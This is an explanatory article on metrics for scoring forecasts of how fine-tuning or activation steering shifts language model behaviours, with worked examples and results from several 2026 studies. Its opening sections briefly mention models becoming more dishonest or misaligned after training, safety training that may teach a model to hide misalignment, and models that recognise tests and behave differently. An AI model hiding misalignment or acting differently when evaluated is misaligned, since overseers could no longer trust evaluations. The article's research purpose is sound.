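# Choosing metrics to evaluate predictions of language model behaviour: rank correlation, sign agreement, AUROC and top-k precision

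## What does a forecast of language model behaviour predict, and what can be scored?

The language models behind chat assistants have fairly stable tendencies in how they answer. Some flatter the user, some refuse too readily, and some pad every reply with examples. A behaviour is any such tendency that someone can measure, either as a rate (how often the model does it) or as a score (how strongly, on some scale).

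Developers can change a language model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset) or steering it (altering its internal state while it runs). Both interventions tend to change behaviours that nobody meant to change. A shift is the measured change in one behaviour after an intervention, including its sign. For example, if a model tells users what they want to hear in 20% of test conversations before fine-tuning and in 31% afterwards, the shift in sycophancy is +11 percentage points. A forecast is a number that a person or a method gives for each behaviour before anyone has measured its shift.

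In 2026, several research groups built methods for making such forecasts and scored the results with different metrics. The same forecast can score well on one metric and poorly on another.

### Why anyone wants the number in advance

Developers can measure a behaviour after the change, and mostly do, but they have to know what to measure. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which few people would have known where to look. A business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, turned out to increase dishonesty after deployment. Training on outdated bird names gave models a 19th-century persona, and training on insecure code made models misaligned in conversations unrelated to code. Only dozens of such cases were known, so Ye and colleagues automated the search for more. The search produced 6,575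 datasets that resemble ordinary training data and raise one of eight target behaviours. Since the search optimised the datasets for this effect, the count shows that such data is easy to make but is little evidence of how often it occurs by accident.

An audit after training also catches problems late. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how developers then either trace the fault to the training data and filter that data, or add safety training. Repeated safety training can overfit to the tests that revealed the fault, and may teach the model to hide its misalignment. A forecast would let developers change the data before a misaligned model exists. This would be even more useful where AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments and no person would notice the result.

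Forecasting can also be faster than fine-tuning a model to see the effect. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on innocuous-looking data that instils a liking for pandas. The fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, while their forecast of its effect took 449 seconds.

Before releasing a model, labs need to know how it is likely to behave in real use, as well as what it can do (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Ordinary pre-release tests are a poor guide to how it will behave. According to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), these tests cover too few uses and rely on prompts that testers picked because they provoke failures, and models sometimes recognise the tests and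 behave differently.

### Rates, shifts and events

The simplest thing to forecast is a rate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) divide each test of behaviour into conditions and forecast one rate per condition. In their sycophancy test, a condition is one subject from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Williams and colleagues also forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after release.

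A forecast of a shift predicts the sign and size of a change in behaviour. It is useful to anyone who is about to intervene on a model and wants to know which behaviours will change.

The third possible target is an event, which either happens or does not. An exceedance event occurs when a shift is at least as large as a stated threshold. Chen and colleagues forecast roughly this kind of event, namely whether fine-tuning raises a failure mode significantly and by more than harmless training data would. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), the event occurs if the fine-tuned model, given 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of a single training sequence, reproduces the next 50 exactly.

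An event's base rate is the share of all cases in which it occurs. A forecaster who predicts "yes" for every case will be right exactly that often, without any skill. Ye and colleagues use the term differently, to mean the rate at which a model shows a behaviour before any fine-tuning.

One measurement can serve for all of these targets. In the panda experiment, Qwen3-14B named the panda as its favourite animal in 13.4% of answers before fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards. The final rate is 30.0%, the shift is +16.6 points, and with a threshold of 10 points the event occurred. The rates can't be recovered from the event or the shift alone. A "yes" could mean a rise of 11 points or 80, and a shift of +16.6 points doesn't show whether the behaviour is now rare or common. The choice of target therefore limits the choice of metric, because a forecaster who only predicted whether there would be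 a change can't be scored on its size.

### What a forecaster has to go on

A forecast of what fine-tuning will do can start from the training data. Chen and colleagues have a language model rate how coherently and how broadly the dataset pushes towards misbehaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) study preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. They use interpretability tools to break the answers down into concepts, then test statistically which concepts distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The model may learn these concepts, including unwanted ones.

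Other methods use the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, from before the intervention. Wang and colleagues run the model on the candidate data before training it on them, and average its activations. They then add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and count how often the unwanted behaviour appears. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) presents a method that forecasts an answer's activations before the model generates the first token. One use is screening for rare behaviours, which otherwise requires sampling a great many answers until a bad one appears.

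Another way to forecast a model's behaviour is to ask the model. Blandfort and Pawar ask models how often they would cave in, misuse a tool or lie, and ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general" as a control. They also forecast a model's rates from the average of other models' measured rates. Chen and colleagues try a version of this with weaker models that they had fine-tuned on the same data. Forecasts from other models are convenient because someone has often measured those models already, but they can only predict behaviour that models have in common.

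Whatever information a forecaster uses, a fair test needs held-out cases, whose outcomes nobody used to build or tune the forecaster. It is easy to break this rule slightly. For example, Wang and colleagues try injection strengths from 0 to 8 and take the best result as their prediction, but it is not clear how a user who does not yet know the outcome would choose the strength.

### The steering study

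*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete real example. It measures how steering each behaviour on a long list affects all the others. Activation steering changes a model's answers without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector, the steering direction, to the model's activations while it generates text. Researchers usually obtain the direction by comparing activations on prompts that express a behaviour with activations on prompts that suppress it, and a coefficient sets the strength of the steering. Ong and colleagues have in mind a user who wants something harmless, such as shorter answers, and may weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

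They fixed a list of 67 behaviours in advance, including empathy, analogy use, initiative, refusal strictness and the habit of adding security checks to code. They extracted one steering direction per behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, and steered three models whose parameters anyone can download (Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B). They counted a direction as valid only if it reliably changed its own behaviour, which left 52 valid directions on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. The remaining behaviours stayed on the list because other directions might affect them.

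A side effect can only show up on prompts that give the behaviour a chance to appear, so Ong and colleagues wrote six sets of 16 prompts, ranging from vague requests ("Book me a flight.") to questions on the edge of harm. For each steered behaviour, each model wrote four answers to each prompt at each of five steering strengths, which makes 1,920 answers per behaviour and about 128,000 per model. The judge, a separate language model called Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. This produced more than eight million scores for each steered model.

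The shifts come out of these scores in three steps:

1. For one prompt, fit a straight line to the judge's score for behaviour $j$ against the strength of steering on behaviour $i$. The slope is the number of judge points gained per unit of strength.
2. Average the slopes over the 96 prompts. The result is $M_{ij}$.
3. Multiply by $w_i$, the width of the range of strengths over which the model still writes coherent text, to get the shift $\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$.

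The last step is needed because some directions can be pushed much harder than others, so the raw slopes are not comparable. A slope of 5 over a usable range 0.1 wide gives a shift of +0.5, which means the judge's score rises by half a point from one end of the range to the other. A straight line is a simplification. A check found curvature in 12 to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, though it was slight.

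The shifts form a matrix with one row per steered behaviour and one column per measured behaviour. Each row is a profile, the list of shifts that one intervention causes across all measured behaviours. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. Most effects are smaller, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points among those that passed a significance test. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs passed, depending on the model, so the base rate for any change in a behaviour is high and finding some side effect is easy.

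This study measures shifts in a judge model's scores, which may not match what a human reader would notice. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers it re-scored in nearly the same order. But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge met the standard set in advance on only four.

The forecaster sees none of the steered answers. It has the model's parameters, the steering direction and between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model. From the ordinary answers Ong and colleagues fit a linear map $W$, which predicts how activations at the layer where steering enters carry over to a layer four or five steps further on. They also fit a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, a direction in that later layer along which the judge's score tends to rise. The forecast for steering direction $v_i$ is then

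$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\ r_j \rangle,$$

which means: carry the steering direction forward through the map and see how far it points along the probe. A positive number forecasts a rise and a negative one a fall. The formula leaves out common scaling factors, so the numbers give an order and a direction but no size in judge points.

Ong and colleagues test forecasts by holding out whole behaviours. In one version they remove a steered behaviour's entire row and forecast it, as if the steering direction were new. In the other they remove an entire column, as if nobody had ever measured that behaviour under steering. They repeat this for every eligible behaviour. Hiding single cells would have been a much easier test, because a method with access to the rest of the matrix could guess a missing cell from the other cells in its row and column. The main results cover only the measured behaviours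 that the probes detect reliably in ordinary text, which makes the task easier and leaves 42, 37 and 46 of the 67.

### Ten behaviours and two forecasters

A matrix with thousands of cells is too big to score by hand, so the invented example below has only ten behaviours. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model and measures each behaviour before and after, and two forecasters have each committed beforehand to a number for each behaviour.

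| Behaviour | Measured shift (percentage points) | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verbosity | +24 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Sycophancy | +11 | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| Giving examples | +5 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Humour | +3 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Citing sources | +1 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Empathy | −2 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Clarifying questions | −4 | −0.80 | 0.25 |
| Hedging | −7 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Refusal | −12 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
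| Admitting error | −18 | −0.75 | −0.80 |

The column of measured shifts is one profile. The forecasts are in arbitrary units, as in the steering study, so only comparisons between the numbers in a column, and between those numbers and zero, matter. A forecast of 0.70 for verbosity does not mean 70 points or a 70% chance.

The base rate depends on how the event is defined. If the event is a move of at least 10 points in either direction, it occurred for verbosity, sycophancy, refusal and admitting error, so the base rate is 4 in 10. If only rises of at least 10 points count, the base rate is 2 in 10.

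Someone who has to act on these forecasts might ask any of four questions. Each question has its own metric, and neither forecaster scores better on all four metrics.

- Which order will the behaviours fall in, from the largest rise to the largest fall? Rank correlation measures how closely the forecast order matches the measured one, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match.
- Which direction will each behaviour move? Sign agreement is the share of shifts for which the forecaster correctly predicted up or down.
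- Which changes will be large? AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it.
- Which behaviours should someone check first? Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked forecasts for which the event occurred.

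## Does the forecast put behaviours in the right order?

A forecast in arbitrary units can still correctly rank behaviours from the largest rise to the largest fall. Researchers usually score this ranking with Pearson's r, Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, which all run from −1 to 1. Rho and tau are rank correlations, so they depend only on how the forecast and the results order the behaviours, while r also depends on how far apart the values are.

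### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Let $f_j$ be the forecast for behaviour $j$ and $s_j$ its measured shift, with $\bar f$ and $\bar s$ the averages over all $n$ behaviours. Pearson's coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (f_j - \bar f)(s_j - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (f_j - \bar f)^2 \; \sum_j (s_j - \bar s)^2}}.$$

On a plot of shifts against forecasts, r measures how close the points come to a straight line. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves r unchanged, so forecasters can use either percentage points or fractions. Other transformations can change r. In the invented example, Forecaster 1 has r = 0.80 and Forecaster 2 has r = 0.42. If Forecaster 1 had submitted the cubes of the same numbers, the behaviours would be in the same order but r would fall to 0.66.

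One extreme value can also dominate r. Suppose verbosity had risen by 80 points instead of 24. Both forecasters expected a large rise, and their scores would become 0.60 and 0.54. That single behaviour would remove most of the difference between their scores.

Spearman's rho avoids both problems. It replaces every number by its rank in its own list, and is then simply Pearson's r calculated on the ranks. When no values are tied, this simplifies to

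$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the forecast rank and the measured rank of behaviour $j$. Any increasing transformation of the forecasts or of the shifts leaves the ranks alone, and therefore leaves rho alone. Cubing the forecasts makes no difference, and neither does an 80-point rise in verbosity.

| Behaviour | Measured rank | Forecaster 1: rank | $d^2$ | Forecaster 2: rank | $d^2$ |
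|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verbosity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 36 |
| Giving examples | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Humour | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Citing sources | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Empathy | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Clarifying questions | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Hedging | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Refusal | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 49 |
| Admitting error | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 24 | | 104 |

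With ten behaviours, the denominator is 10 × 99 = 990, so Forecaster 1 has ρ = 1 − 144/990 = 0.85 and Forecaster 2 has ρ = 1 − 624/990 = 0.37. Sycophancy and refusal account for 85 of Forecaster 2's 104 points, because squaring makes one large misplacement count much more than several small ones.

Kendall's tau works with pairs. Take any two behaviours and ask whether the forecast puts them in the same order as the measurement. If $C$ pairs are in the right order and $D$ in the wrong order, then

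$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Ten behaviours make 45 pairs. Forecaster 1 orders 38 correctly and 7 incorrectly, so τ = (38 − 7)/45 = 0.69. Forecaster 2 orders 28 correctly and 17 incorrectly, so τ = (28 − 17)/45 = 0.24. As with rho, any increasing transformation leaves tau unchanged.

The share of pairs in the right order is called pairwise accuracy. If this share is $A$ and there are no ties, then the share in the wrong order is $1 - A$, and tau is the difference between them:

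$$\tau = A - (1 - A) = 2A - 1.$$

Pairwise accuracy and tau therefore give the same information on different scales. Forecaster 1's accuracy is 84% and Forecaster 2's is 62%, while guessing would give about 50%. Pairwise accuracy is easier to explain to someone who uses the forecast. Tau is often closer to zero than rho for the same forecasts, as it is here, so a tau from one study shouldn't be compared directly with a rho from another.

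Ties are common in data about behaviour. A rate estimated from ten runs can take only eleven values, and a forecaster who answers "up", "down" or "no change" has only three. For rho, tied items share the average of the ranks they would have occupied, and Pearson's formula on those ranks replaces the shortcut above. For tau, a tied pair counts as neither right nor wrong. The simplest version, tau-a, still divides by the total number of pairs, $N$, so ties pull the score towards zero. Tau-b corrects for this by dividing $C - D$ by $\sqrt{(N - T_f)(N - T_s)}$, where $T_f$ and $T_s$ are the numbers of pairs tied in the forecasts and in the measurements. The identity with pairwise accuracy is exact only when there are no ties.

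### Ranking by signed shift or by size

So far the ranking has run from the largest rise to the largest fall. The behaviours could instead be ranked by the absolute size of the shift, so that a fall of 18 points comes above a rise of 11. When both the forecasts and the measured shifts are ranked this way, Forecaster 1's rho drops from 0.85 to 0.41 and Forecaster 2's rises from 0.37 to 0.98, so Forecaster 2 now scores higher.

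Forecaster 2 correctly predicted which behaviours would change a lot but sometimes got the direction wrong, as with the large forecasts for sycophancy (−0.60) and refusal (+0.70). This is close to the worst possible mistake in a signed ranking, because it moves a large effect to the other end of the list, but it makes no difference in a ranking by size. Forecaster 1 made the opposite mistake, predicting the largest changes in giving examples and asking clarifying questions, which moved by only 5 and 4 points. This lowers the score for a signed ranking only slightly, since both behaviours were still at the correct end of the list.

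The signed version suits someone who wants to know what the model will be like after the change. The unsigned version is more useful to an auditor who can test only a few behaviours, because each test will show the direction of the change. A paper that reports "rank correlation" without specifying the version omits a choice that can matter more than the one between rho and tau.

When Ong and colleagues score signed profiles, their forecaster does better than a baseline that predicts each behaviour's average shift under other steering directions. But the baseline is better at finding the largest side effects in either direction. How much a behaviour moves depends mostly on the behaviour itself, since some move easily whatever one steers. Whether it rises or falls depends more on the particular pair of steered and measured behaviours.

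### Why the steering study used Spearman

Ong and colleagues give two reasons for choosing rho. First, the judge's scores are ordinal, so a 4 shows more of the behaviour than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 1 to 2. Second, the order of the side effects reproduces better than their exact sizes.

The first reason is sound, but rho only partly solves the problem. The shifts come from slopes fitted to judge scores, and fitting a slope already treats the steps on the scale as equal. Ranking the slopes afterwards protects against distortion in the slopes, but not in the scores used to fit them.

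On the second reason, the researchers measured the side effects twice, on separate halves of the prompts. The order of the shifts agreed well between halves, with a rho of 0.73 to 0.86 depending on the model. On Gemma-3-4B, they also measured how far each side effect in a given set of prompts departs from its own average over all six sets. These departures agreed between halves with a Pearson correlation of only 0.28. This is a good argument against forecasting a separate size for each kind of prompt, but a weaker one against forecasting the average shift, which is also a size and did reproduce.

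The main results are averages of rho over held-out behaviours, either steered (a row of the matrix) or measured (a column). Cosine similarity, a common heuristic, measures how closely two steering directions point the same way. Whitened cosine similarity first corrects for all the directions leaning towards a few shared ones. The direct probe is the full method without the map $W$.

| Method | New steered behaviour: Gemma-3-4B / Gemma-3-12B / Qwen2.5-7B | New measured behaviour: same models |
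|---|---|---|
| Propagation (full method) | 0.35 / 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.37 |
| Direct probe | 0.29 / 0.34 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.29 / 0.24 |
| Cosine similarity, whitened | 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.28 / 0.32 / 0.21 |
| Cosine similarity, raw | 0.15 / 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.14 / 0.23 |

The full method beats raw cosine similarity in all six comparisons, and five of the differences are statistically significant. Its lead over the whitened version is less consistent, because on the two Gemma models it is no better at predicting a new measured behaviour. Including all 67 behaviours, even those the probes detect poorly, lowers the scores for a new steered behaviour to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27.

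The pairwise results make a rho of 0.35 easier to picture. The forecast puts 58 to 62% of all pairs of measured behaviours in the right order, about the same as Forecaster 2 in the invented example. That figure combines easy and hard pairs. Among the quarter of pairs with the smallest measured difference, the forecast gets 48 to 53% right, no better than guessing. This is little evidence against the forecaster, because a reference method that actually steers the model and reads the result off its activations gets only 49 to 52% of the same pairs right. Among the quarter with the largest difference, the forecast gets 70 to 73% right and the reference method 71 to 79%.

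In the invented example, too, both forecasters do better on pairs that are further apart. Of the 45 pairs, 27 are at least 10 points apart. Forecaster 1 orders 25 of those correctly (93%) and 13 of the 18 closer pairs (72%), while Forecaster 2 orders 19 (70%) and 9 (50%). Overall pairwise accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many near-ties the list contains, and equally good forecasters can get different scores in studies that use different lists. Reporting accuracy by gap size, as Ong and colleagues do, is much more informative.

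### When Pearson and Spearman disagree

Pearson's r and Spearman's rho can differ widely for the same forecasts. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) report both in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*. They train a copy of a reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to read one of the original model's runs and forecast what that model would do in other runs. One task is to forecast rerun consistency, the chance that another run on the same question gives the same answer. The other is to forecast counterfactual sensitivity, which is how much less often the model would give that answer if one piece of the question were removed. For comparison, they ask Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to make the same forecasts from the run, without training on the task.

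| Task and data | Trained forecaster: rho / r | Claude Opus 4.6: rho / r |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual sensitivity, all data | 0.73 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.89 |
| Counterfactual sensitivity, RuleTaker (logic puzzles) | 0.67 / 0.97 | 0.65 / 0.96 |
| Rerun consistency, RuleTaker | 0.63 / 0.89 | 0.07 / 0.69 |
| Rerun consistency, FEVEROUS (fact-checking) | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.48 |

On the logic puzzles, the trained forecaster has an almost perfect r but only a decent rho. The way the outcomes are calculated suggests why. For each piece of the question, Levy and colleagues compare how often the model gives its original answer with and without that piece, using about ten runs each time, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. If removing a piece makes no difference, or makes the original answer more common, the outcome is exactly 0. A logic puzzle usually contains many statements that don't affect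 the answer and a few that do, so most outcomes are probably at or near 0, with a smaller group near 1.

Data like this is easy for r and hard for rho. Suppose a share $p$ of the outcomes are exactly 1 and the rest exactly 0, and a forecaster gives every item in the first group a number close to 1 and every item in the second a number close to 0. Its r will be almost 1. But the forecasts within each group will differ slightly, while the outcomes within each group are all tied, so the two sets of ranks can't match. In a long list without ties among the forecasts, rho comes out at

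$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.2$ this is 0.69, close to the 0.67 in the table, even though the forecaster has separated the two groups perfectly. When the outcome has only two values, rho is a rescaled AUROC. Nearly tied outcomes don't provide much evidence about the right order either, since with ten runs a difference between 0 and 0.1 can be luck.

A low rho may therefore mean only that most of the list has no real order to find, and a high r may mean only that the forecaster can tell two groups apart. Claude's forecasts of rerun consistency on the logic puzzles have a rho of 0.07 and an r of 0.69, so they would look useless if a paper reported only rho but respectable if it reported only r. On the fact-checking data, Claude is ahead of the trained forecaster by rho but behind by r. Both gaps are small and rest on only 75 test questions with five runs each, so this reversal shouldn't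 be given much weight.

Levy and colleagues report rho in their main text because stretching or squeezing the forecasts doesn't change it as long as their order stays the same. This is fair to Claude and GPT-5.4, which had no chance to learn the scale. A histogram of the outcomes would still help the reader more than a second coefficient, because it would show whether the outcomes differ enough to rank.

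### Choosing among candidates

A developer choosing between training datasets or base models also needs a ranking, of candidates rather than behaviours. Studies of this problem forecast benchmark scores instead of side effects, but they use the same metrics. Pairwise accuracy is popular because comparing each pair resembles choosing between two candidates.

The clearest case comes from Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 text corpora and asked whether the small models show which corpus will produce the best large one. Earlier work had mostly reported the error in the predicted score of the large model. That number can't settle the choice, because an error of two points is harmless if the best corpus leads by five and may be fatal if it leads by one. So they defined "decision accuracy". For a set $\mathcal P$ of pairs of corpora,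 with predicted scores $\hat y$ and actual scores $y$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|} \sum_{(A,B) \in \mathcal P} \mathbb{I}\big(\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A - \hat y_B) = \operatorname{sign}(y_A - y_B)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is pairwise accuracy, with the detail that a tie in the predictions counts as a mistake unless the actual scores are tied as well.

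Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs. Ranking the corpora by the performance of 150-million-parameter models trained on them orders about 80% of the pairs correctly for billion-parameter models, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.6. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a more elaborate method, which extrapolates a curve fitted to results at several small sizes. None ordered more pairs correctly for the same amount of computing. Accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models were enough to predict the order on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, predictions were barely better than guessing until the large models themselves were partly trained.

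Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They show a small model solutions written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record how well it predicts each next token, instead of asking it to solve the problems itself. A small model that fails every problem can still predict some solutions better than others. On the same 25 corpora, their best measure reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the large model. Ranking by benchmark scores needs roughly 10,000 times as much compute as their measure to do equally well.

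They also ranked 18 finished reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks and reported rho. On benchmarks held out from fitting, a learned combination of 80 measures averaged 0.81. The best single measure, chosen without looking at the held-out benchmarks, scored 0.54, and the usual proxy, how well each model predicts ordinary web text, scored 0.36.

A forecaster can put results in the right order even when its predicted scores are inaccurate. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked language models to predict what score GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved on a test from a written description of it. Their collection of 2,290 such results is called EvalCast. GPT-5's forecasts were off by almost 15 points on average on a 0–100 scale, which is too much for most purposes. They then compared pairs of results from the same paper, dataset, model and set-up,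 which differed only in the part of the dataset tested. GPT-5 ordered these pairs much better than chance, and better still when the actual scores were far apart. Qwen3-32B's average error was only 4 to 5 points larger than GPT-5's, but its pairwise accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower. Matching the pairs probably explains part of why GPT-5 ordered results better than its average error would suggest, since any error it makes about the whole dataset affects both members of a pair and cancels out.

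*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines its task as ranking base models by how well they will do after further training, but reports Pearson's r, which measures linear fit rather than order. The correlation reaches 0.91 on one benchmark. Because the models range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, a forecast can get a high r by separating weak models from strong ones and still be unreliable for a developer choosing between two similar candidates. In the paper's one direct test of a close choice, its method ranked a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters above an older one with 7 billion, and the smaller model did turn out better after reinforcement learning.

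Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, works out the most that someone can lose by trusting a forecast with a high correlation. The loss is the gap between the best candidate and the one that the forecast puts first, averaged over tasks if there is a separate choice for each task. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat models, has a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with human votes over 38 models, but this alone guarantees nothing about the quality of the model it would pick. A Pearson correlation of 0.9 also guarantees nothing once there are fifteen or more candidates. In the *DataDecide* data, the scores of models with 530 million parameters correlate at 0.977 with those of the large models, yet a forecast with that correlation could pick the worst corpus on every benchmark. This is partly because the correlation pools several benchmarks, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just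 by knowing which benchmarks are easy.

These are worst cases, and real forecasters rarely come near them. Viola also used hundreds of automatic metrics for machine translation to check which statistic best tracks the actual loss. Pearson's r typically had a Kendall correlation of 0.32 with low loss, compared with 0.56 for pairwise accuracy. Pairwise accuracy is therefore the better guide for choosing among candidates, though a rough one.

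### Giving the top of the list more weight

Pairwise accuracy and rho give the order of two behaviours that barely moved as much weight as the order at the top, which is a weakness when only part of the list matters. In a perfect forecast of the ten behaviours, swapping the citing-sources and empathy predictions lowers rho by 0.012, although those behaviours moved by only +1 and −2 points. Swapping the verbosity and sycophancy predictions instead lowers it by the same amount, although those behaviours moved by +24 and +11.

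A forecast with high decision accuracy can still be seriously wrong for choosing among candidates. For example, a forecast could order 24 of the 25 corpora in *DataDecide* perfectly but put the worst one first. Only 24 of the 300 pairs would be wrong, so its decision accuracy would be 0.92, better than the 0.85 that Patel and colleagues count as a success. But a developer who trained on the first corpus in the list would have made the worst available choice.

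One reply is to use a rank measure that gives more weight to the top. AP correlation, which comes from research on search engines, is a modified version of Kendall's tau. Go down the forecast's list from the second place, and at each place $i$ count how many of the items above it really belong above it. Call this number $C_i$. Then

$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{C_i}{i-1} - 1.$$

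A wrong pair near the top lowers AP correlation more because each item's fraction is calculated over the items ranked above it, and there are fewer of those near the top. A single mistake reduces the fraction from 1 to 0 in second place, but only from 1 to 8/9 in tenth. In the invented example, AP correlation gives Forecaster 1 a score of 0.52 and Forecaster 2 a score of 0.25, compared with 0.69 and 0.24 for ordinary tau. Forecaster 1 scores lower on AP correlation because it put "giving examples" above "verbosity". The forecast with the worst corpus in first place drops from 0.84 to 0.69, which is still too high for such a bad first choice.

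AP correlation gives the most weight to the top of the forecast's list, so it penalises a bad first pick heavily but penalises placing the best candidate last only lightly. Swapping the two lists reverses this, and averaging both versions penalises the two mistakes equally. In a signed ranking of shifts, the largest decreases are at the bottom, where the measure gives the least weight. Ranking by absolute size moves them to the top but ignores errors of direction, and the scores become 0.14 for Forecaster 1 and 0.92 for Forecaster 2.

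Another option is to weight mistakes by the size of the measured gap, wherever they occur in the list. Viola recommends a metric of this kind, the mean maximum rank violation, for choices made separately on each task. For each item, it takes the largest measured gap between that item and any item the forecast puts on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all items. Lower is better. Swapping citing sources and empathy in a perfect forecast raises the score from 0 to 0.6 percentage points, while swapping verbosity and sycophancy raises it to 2.6. Forecaster 1 scores 9.5 points and Forecaster 2 scores 12.4. They are closer on this metric than on tau because Forecaster 1's few mistakes include some large ones. The metric requires the size of the measured gaps to be meaningful. This holds for percentage points, but for a judge's scores on a scale from 1 to 4 it means assuming equal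 steps, which Ong and colleagues chose rho to avoid.

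## Does the forecast get the direction of change right?

A forecast can put behaviours in the right order and still be wrong about which ones will rise. If Forecaster 1 in the invented example added 1 to every number, rho would stay at 0.85, but all ten forecasts would now be rises, and five of the ten behaviours fell. Sign agreement checks the direction alone. With forecasts $f_j$ and measured shifts $s_j$ for $n$ behaviours, it is

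$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \mathbb{I}\big(\operatorname{sign}(f_j) = \operatorname{sign}(s_j)\big).$$

Forecaster 1 gets 9 of 10 directions right, missing only citing sources, which rose by a single point. Forecaster 2 gets 5 of 10.

Sign agreement only makes sense if a forecast of zero means "no change". Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, but adding a constant can change it. The steering forecasts of Ong and colleagues meet this condition, because a steering direction of zero length gives a forecast of zero. A rating from 1 to 10 of how strongly a dataset encourages flattery has no such zero, so someone would first have to choose a cut-off. The metric also needs a rule for exact zeros. The Python library statsmodels, for example, counts a shift as "up" only if it is greater than zero.

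### The baseline is the commoner sign

People tend to compare sign agreement with a coin flip, which gets 50%. The right comparison is with a forecaster who always guesses the commoner sign. Suppose 80 of 100 shifts are rises. One forecaster says "up" every time, and a selective forecaster sometimes says "down":

| | Measured up | Measured down |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constant forecaster says up | 80 | 20 |
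| Constant forecaster says down | 0 | 0 |
| Selective forecaster says up | 64 | 4 |
| Selective forecaster says down | 16 | 16 |

Both forecasters are right 80 times. The constant forecaster's 80% shows no skill, because it would have scored the same whichever 20 behaviours fell. The selective forecaster correctly predicted 16 of the 20 falls.

The Peirce score distinguishes the constant forecaster from the selective one. It is the share of rises the forecaster called "up" minus the share of falls it called "up". The constant forecaster scores 80/80 − 20/20 = 0, the selective forecaster scores 64/80 − 4/20 = 0.6, and a perfect forecaster would score 1. In the invented example, Forecaster 1 scores 0.8 and Forecaster 2 scores 0.

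A simpler correction is to subtract the baseline from the raw score. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, recommends this after investigating a result from finance. A fine-tuned version of TimesFM, a Google model for forecasting time series, had seemed to predict the direction of share prices over about six months with roughly 80% accuracy, but that figure came from only about 45 test periods in a rising market. When Cheung recreated the conditions with many more stocks, the model was right 62.6% of the time, while always predicting a rise would have been right 70.4% of the time.

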